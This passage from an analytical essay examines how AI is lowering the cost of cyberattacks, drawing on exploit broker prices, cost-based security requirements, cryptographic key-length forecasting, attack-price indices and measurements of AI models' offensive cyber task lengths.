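Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, should make exploit chains for new iPhones more expensive with or without AI. The phone's chip gives each block of memory a hidden tag, and a program can use the block only if it presents the matching tag. In the earlier example of the malicious photo, the extra data would spill into a block with a different tag, and the phone would shut down the app before the attacker's instructions could run. An attacker would need a way to learn or match the tags, or a different kind of flaw.

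The cause of Apple's own price increase is also unclear. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million two months after the iPhone 17 came out and several months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Stronger protections and competition from spyware companies explain the increase at least as well as AI does. A broker could help distinguish these causes by listing separate prices for iPhone 17 exploits and exploits for older models. AI can search the software on both, but only the iPhone 17 checks memory tags, so a widening price gap would point to that protection.

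Sanctions could raise or lower exploit prices. They have generally barred Americans from dealing with Operation Zero since February 2026, so it might have to offer more to attract the remaining sellers. Researchers who would have sold to it may go to its competitors instead and lower prices there. Crowdfense's maximum prices haven't changed, so they don't show either effect.

More government customers would raise prices even if exploits became cheaper to build, as the demand for Signal exploits during the war in Ukraine suggests. Their purchases are mostly secret, so outsiders can't subtract this effect from a published price. Offers inflated for advertising are easier to spot. In August 2025, a new company offered eight times as much as Operation Zero for a phone exploit chain, and a change in building costs wouldn't explain such a gap between two offers from the same month.

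Nearly all the changes that we can confidently attribute to AI are in bounties, where the makers gave their reasons. We have no comparable evidence for brokers.

### How old a price list is

Attack costs can now change much faster than price lists for exploits and bounties. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes tests of whether public AI models could find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. No model found it in May 2026. One found it in July for $43, and another test in September took 13 minutes and cost $4.24, about a tenth as much. This is a single flaw, chosen by a company that sells AI-driven security tests, and finding it is only one step towards a working attack on Chrome.

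Google's maximum for a Chrome chain dates from August 2024, when it announced what Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* lists as a major update to its rewards. Crowdfense's maximums are about as old. If the cost of building an exploit halves every m months, a list that was accurate t months ago now overstates the cost by a factor of

2^(t / m)

If costs halve every six months, a two-year-old price list would overstate them by a factor of 16. But if makers have fixed the easy flaws and an exploit chain now needs deeper ones, an old list understates the cost.

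Brokers' published prices are maximums, so a broker such as Crowdfense could halve what it pays for an ordinary iPhone chain without changing its list. The cut would show only in transaction prices, which can take years to come out. The $900,000 that the FBI paid for its passcode bypass became public about a year after the sale, but Azimuth's involvement took five years to emerge. The terms of Williams's 2022 contract came out only through his prosecution. If AI has already changed what governments pay for exploits in 2026, the first reliable figures may not appear for years.

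## Whether a cost-based definition stays stable

Security requirements often stay in force for years, long after the prices they were based on are out of date. Suppose a company signed a contract in 2024 that requires its supplier's system to withstand anyone with $1 million to spend. If AI has since made attacks cheaper, $1 million now buys more of them. The two companies could keep the sum, keep the level of ability that $1 million bought in 2024, or adjust the sum every year to match prices.

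### Three definitions

With a budget fixed at $1 million, the supplier works out every year what an attacker could buy with that sum. The requirement gets stricter whenever attacks get cheaper, so an unchanged system can pass one year and fail the next. This is inconvenient for the supplier, but it reflects the danger, because a gang that had $1 million in 2024 probably still has it. The definition fails if attacks become so cheap that no affordable system can pass. People would then probably ignore the requirement.

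A contract that fixes the capability describes what the attacker can do, such as everything ten experienced professionals could do in four months in 2024. The test stays the same, but the supplier has to recalculate who has this capability. The supplier can easily forget to do this, because a system can keep passing the test while more attackers gain the capability.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows how quickly this can happen. In its research, novices and people with some technical background found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Now people with no security expertise can solve all of them with an AI agent. If a company considered its system safe from amateurs because breaking in was as hard as solving one of these puzzles, it would now be wrong.

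A budget can be revised by pricing a basket of attack tasks on a fixed date each year and adjusting the budget to match. If the basket's price falls from $1 million to $500,000, so does the budget. This keeps the requirement about as hard to meet. But a gang that still has $1 million now falls outside the definition, even though it can buy two baskets instead of one. A defender who lowers the budget as prices fall therefore also has to check how much money attackers have.

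| Definition | What stays constant | What the defender recalculates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The sum | What the sum buys, and whether the system withstands it | Cheap attacks can make the requirement impossible to meet |
| Fixed capability | The attacks the system must withstand | What the capability costs, and who can afford it | The system keeps passing while more attackers gain the capability |
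| Revised budget | How much attack the sum buys | The basket's contents and price, then the sum | The sum drops below what real attackers have, or the basket leaves out the tasks they use |

### How cryptographers projected key lengths

The 1996 table of attackers' budgets gave key lengths for a single year. In 2001, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* extended the idea to every year a designer was likely to need, up to 2050.

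They started from their assumption that DES was good enough for commercial use until 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 Mips Years, a unit that stands for a year's computing on one old model of minicomputer. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly as the US economy had. The amount of computing that is out of attackers' reach therefore grows like this:

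infeasible computing in year y = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982) / 1.5) × 2^((y − 1982) / 10) Mips Years

Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so the key needs one more bit for every doubling:

key length = 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

For 2026 this gives 89.7, which they round up to 90 bits.

Lenstra and Verheul also estimated the minimum cost of hardware that could break such a key in a day. It rises from about $40 million in 1982 to $841 million in 2026 because attackers' budgets grow. So they kept a constant ratio between the cost of an attack and the money attackers have, while the budget and the capability both changed.

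For RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors, they added a third trend. They assumed better mathematics would halve the effort of factoring every 18 months, as it roughly had over the previous 25 years. The resulting key length for 2026 is 2,236 bits.

Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it. For example, a company that trusted DES until 1995 can use the table row for 13 years earlier, which lowers the recommendation for 2005 from 74 bits to 64.

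The method also did fairly well on past data. From a 1980 design for a $50 million machine that would break DES in two days, it predicts that a $1 million machine would take about six hours in 1993. A detailed 1993 design would have taken 3.5 hours. When its designer, Mike Wiener, presented it at a conference, somebody offered him a similar five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. If the offer was serious, published work was well behind what some people could do. The method did worse for 1998, when the EFF's machine was about 24 times slower than predicted, apparently because small machines get less computing per dollar.

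Lenstra and Verheul based their recommendations on computing effort because they found that cost comparisons depended on subjective choices. For example, newspapers advertised PCs for anything from nothing to $450, and Lenstra and Verheul settled on $100 for a stripped-down one. When they required equal cost instead of equal effort, the RSA key size for 2026 fell from 2,236 bits to 1,792.

Official recommendations now call for keys longer than 90 bits. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists 112 bits for the years to 2030 from NIST, the American standards agency, and 128 bits for 2023 to 2026 from the BSI, its German counterpart. A 128-bit key takes about 275 billion times as long to find as a 90-bit one, but using it adds very little work for the defender. Cryptographers can therefore make up for an uncertain forecast by adding bits.

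### Why software flaws have no such curve

When a company adds defences to its email server, nobody knows in advance how many times harder each one will make an attack, as they would when adding 38 bits to a cryptographic key. Some defences make no difference because attackers take another route.

The key-length projection also depends on the attack staying the same. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that nobody would find a faster way to break an ordinary cipher than trying every key, and that people would stop using any cipher for which somebody did. They warned that "a single bright idea" could ruin a forecast. In the 1980s, a new type of attack suddenly broke a popular family of encryption systems.

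Ideas that suddenly make attacks cheaper are rare in cryptography, but in software every newly discovered flaw has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Breaking into a server might cost $1 million on Monday, a few thousand dollars on Tuesday after somebody publishes a flaw, and $1 million again on Friday once its owner has installed the patch. An average over thousands of programs might look smooth, but the server's owner could learn very little from it about the cost of a break-in on Tuesday.

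AI can also make costs change suddenly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the price of AI services at a given level of ability from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the fall in price came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models went on sale. The price did not fall from January to July 2026. AI models' ability to carry out attacks can also jump, as Mythos Preview's Firefox results showed.

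New protections can push the cost of an attack back up. The cost of computing had no similar reversal, since no event made chips suddenly slower. A forecaster who extrapolated from the cost of iPhone exploits before Apple introduced memory tags would have missed the change.

### When AI does only part of the work

Cheaper AI reduces only the part of an attack's cost that AI can take over:

new cost = old cost × ((1 − a) + a / k)

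Here a is the share of the cost that is work AI can do, and k is how many times cheaper that work becomes.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million and 70% of that pays for work AI can do. If that work becomes 13 times cheaper, its cost falls from $700,000 to about $54,000, and the whole attack costs about $354,000. If it becomes 13 times cheaper again, the total falls only to about $304,000. The total stays above $300,000 unless the other work gets cheaper too.

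The result depends heavily on the 70%:

| Share AI can do | After one thirteenfold fall | After two | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $723,000 | $702,000 | $700,000 |
| 50% | $538,000 | $503,000 | $500,000 |
| 70% | $354,000 | $304,000 | $300,000 |
| 90% | $169,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $86,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |

The factor of 13 is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of how much the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. None of them involves hacking, so the estimate does not measure how fast attacks are getting cheaper. For example, scoring 75% on a difficult science exam cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004. The cost fell by a factor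 of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics.

It also fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a score. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. At that slower rate, the second thirteenfold fall in the example would take about 20 months.

Other estimates vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI found rates between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Zhu reports that *The Price of Progress* (2025) found rates of five- to tenfold, but Zhu's own index fell by only about 40% a year. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and, with data on only a few models, could not establish that it had fallen.

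They disagree partly because Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Epoch AI's approach is closer to an attacker's situation, since he can pick the cheapest model that works. But he needs finished exploits, and a benchmark score doesn't account for the attempts he has to repeat or check.

With Zhu's 40% yearly fall, the million-dollar attack would still cost about $720,000 after a year. With a fivefold fall it would cost $440,000, and with a tenfold fall $370,000. Once the yearly fall is fivefold or more, a defender learns more from estimating the share of work AI can do than from refining the estimate of that fall.

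All of this assumes that AI already does that work. If an attacker still pays people to do it, his first saving would come from switching to AI, and that saving could be far more or far less than thirteenfold.

In this example, defences would probably help most by raising the cost of the work that AI can't do. After the first fall, work that AI can do makes up only $54,000 of the $354,000. If a company made the rest of the attack $54,000 more expensive, perhaps by making stolen logins harder to use, it would cancel out everything the attacker could still gain from cheaper AI.

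### A small attack-price index

A revised budget needs an index, and an index needs a basket. The prices in this one are invented.

| Task | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit for a known flaw | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Exploring a network and copying its data | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Bribing an employee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Phone exploit chain | $3 million | $3.6 million |

In this example, AI has made exploits for known flaws much cheaper and work inside networks somewhat cheaper. Phone chains cost more because the phone makers have used AI to fix the easy flaws. The index compares the cost of one basket in the two years:

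index = 100 × cost of the basket in year 2 / cost of the same basket in year 1

| Basket | Contents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits only | 50 exploits for known flaws | $500,000 | $50,000 | 10 |
| Criminal gang | 20 exploits, 10 networks, 1 bribe | $700,000 | $370,000 | 53 |
| Spy agency | 5 exploits, 10 networks, 2 bribes, 1 phone chain | $3.65 million | $4.06 million | 111 |

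A budget of $1 million would become $100,000, about $530,000 or $1.11 million, depending on the basket of tasks. A research group that prices only the tasks it can test automatically will tend to use something like the first basket, and so will overstate how much cheaper whole attacks have become.

Attackers also change what they buy when prices change. Suppose the gang responds by building 100 exploits instead of 20 and giving up bribery. Its new basket would have cost $1.4 million in year 1 and costs $350,000 in year 2, so the index is 25. The old basket gives an index of 53 for the same gang and the same prices.

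In Zhu's work, an index that followed the price of each AI model from month to month fell by only about 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. The index missed most of the improvement, which came from new models that did more for a similar price. An attack-price index that followed a broker's list could miss changes in the same way. For example, an index built on Crowdfense's unchanged maximums would show no change in the cost of attacking phones.

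A better basket would contain whole attacks, such as copying the customer database of a company with 500 employees, each priced by its cheapest route. The average price of separate tasks can fall by half while the cheapest way into a particular company costs as much as before. Rodriguez and colleagues' "basket of cyber goods" comes closer to this but has no dollar prices.

The tasks also go out of date. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two models completed an AISI test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Once models complete a task nearly every time, its price can still fall, but the task no longer helps an analyst detect new abilities. If the analyst replaces the task, the new basket is hard to compare with the old one, unless the analyst prices both in the same year.

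### Working time as a unit

Another way to describe an attack is by how long it would take a human expert. This figure doesn't shrink when AI gets cheaper, and researchers already use it to compare models.

For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated how long an expert would need for each task in a set of hacking problems. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked for estimates on the rest. It then used each model's results to calculate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

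The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has risen quickly. Peters (2025) found that in June 2025 the best models had an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert six minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study, by Lyptus Research, in which that task length was about three hours. The two studies used different tasks, so the thirtyfold rise is only a rough guide.

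In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. A doubling every 4.7 months is almost a sixfold increase in a year, so a yearly review would be slow for AI. A table with one row per year was detailed enough for Lenstra and Verheul because the computing they considered out of reach grew by only 70% a year.

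Working time depends partly on money, because tokens cost money and a model given more of them can complete longer tasks. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a task length. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. In simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to make the change. Anyone who states an attacker's ability in hours therefore has to state the token budget too.

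An hour also doesn't always represent the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. They found tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

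The tests are also too short to compare models with the attackers that many defenders worry about. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Ten professionals working for four months, like the team in the fixed-capability example, would put in about 6,400 hours, more than 500 times the longest task. The published results don't show whether a model could replace that team.

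A measure based on expert time may also change. Experts finish sooner with AI, so a capability fixed at "four months of expert work" would grow every year unless the contract specified work without AI. As fewer experts work without AI, it will get harder to measure how long they need.

### Using money as the main unit

A budget covers the whole attack, including bribes and rented servers, which working time can't measure and lists of technical tasks usually leave out. Attackers' budgets probably also change more slowly than what the money buys. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that budgets double every ten years, while AISI estimated that AI's abilities double in under five months. A particular attacker can still suddenly become much richer if a government starts funding it, but a requirement tied to a budget should need fewer changes than one tied to a list of abilities.

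The main argument against defining an attacker's capability by money is that nobody can observe many of the prices, so two honest analysts may disagree widely about what $1 million buys. Lenstra and Verheul chose computing effort for a similar reason, even though the prices they needed were published in newspapers. Security testers also need to know which attacks to try, and a sum of money alone doesn't specify them.

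A sensible compromise is to use a fixed budget to decide which attackers matter, and to give testers a dated list of the abilities that budget currently buys. If the system stops passing, the company can decide openly whether to improve it or accept the risk, instead of lowering the budget until the system passes again.

A usable requirement might read, "Until December 2027, an outsider who spends up to $1 million over six months, salaries included, has at most a 10% chance of copying the customer database, using any AI model that is on public sale or free to download." Changing any of these conditions can change whether a system meets the requirement.

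The date matters because an estimate made today may be wrong before the requirement expires. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

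A designer can allow for this by adding a margin, as cryptographers do. Suppose an attack must still cost $1 million in two years, and 70% of today's cost is for work that AI makes 13 times cheaper each year. The attack would have to cost about $3.3 million today. If the share were 90%, it would have to cost about $9.5 million.

The target and the goal matter because a budget too small for one purpose may be ample for another. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, lets an attacker crash a server but not copy its database.

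The required budget can vary more than twentyfold depending on the target success rate. In the earlier example of stolen access, each attempt cost $43,000 and had a 10% chance of working. If attempts are independent, an attacker pays $43,000 for a 10% chance, $301,000 for a slightly better than even chance and $946,000 for a 90% chance. Calling the system "secure up to $500,000" is therefore ambiguous without a success rate.

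A time limit is necessary because money and patience are different resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* treats time as a separate dimension, since a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions and learn from failed attempts. It also includes categories for attacks planned in less than a day or less than a week, because AI may shorten preparation. Waiting helps even more when prices are falling. Today, an attacker with $400,000 can't afford the million-dollar attack in the example, but could if the cost of the AI work fell thirteenfold.

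The requirement must also specify which AI models the attacker can use. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency on recent attacks in which AI agents exploited well-known weaknesses quickly, persistently and cheaply. The attackers used capable open models, which anyone can download, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that GLM-5, an open model, is 5.7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap is typical, a requirement that assumes attackers lack today's best models would need revision in about six months.
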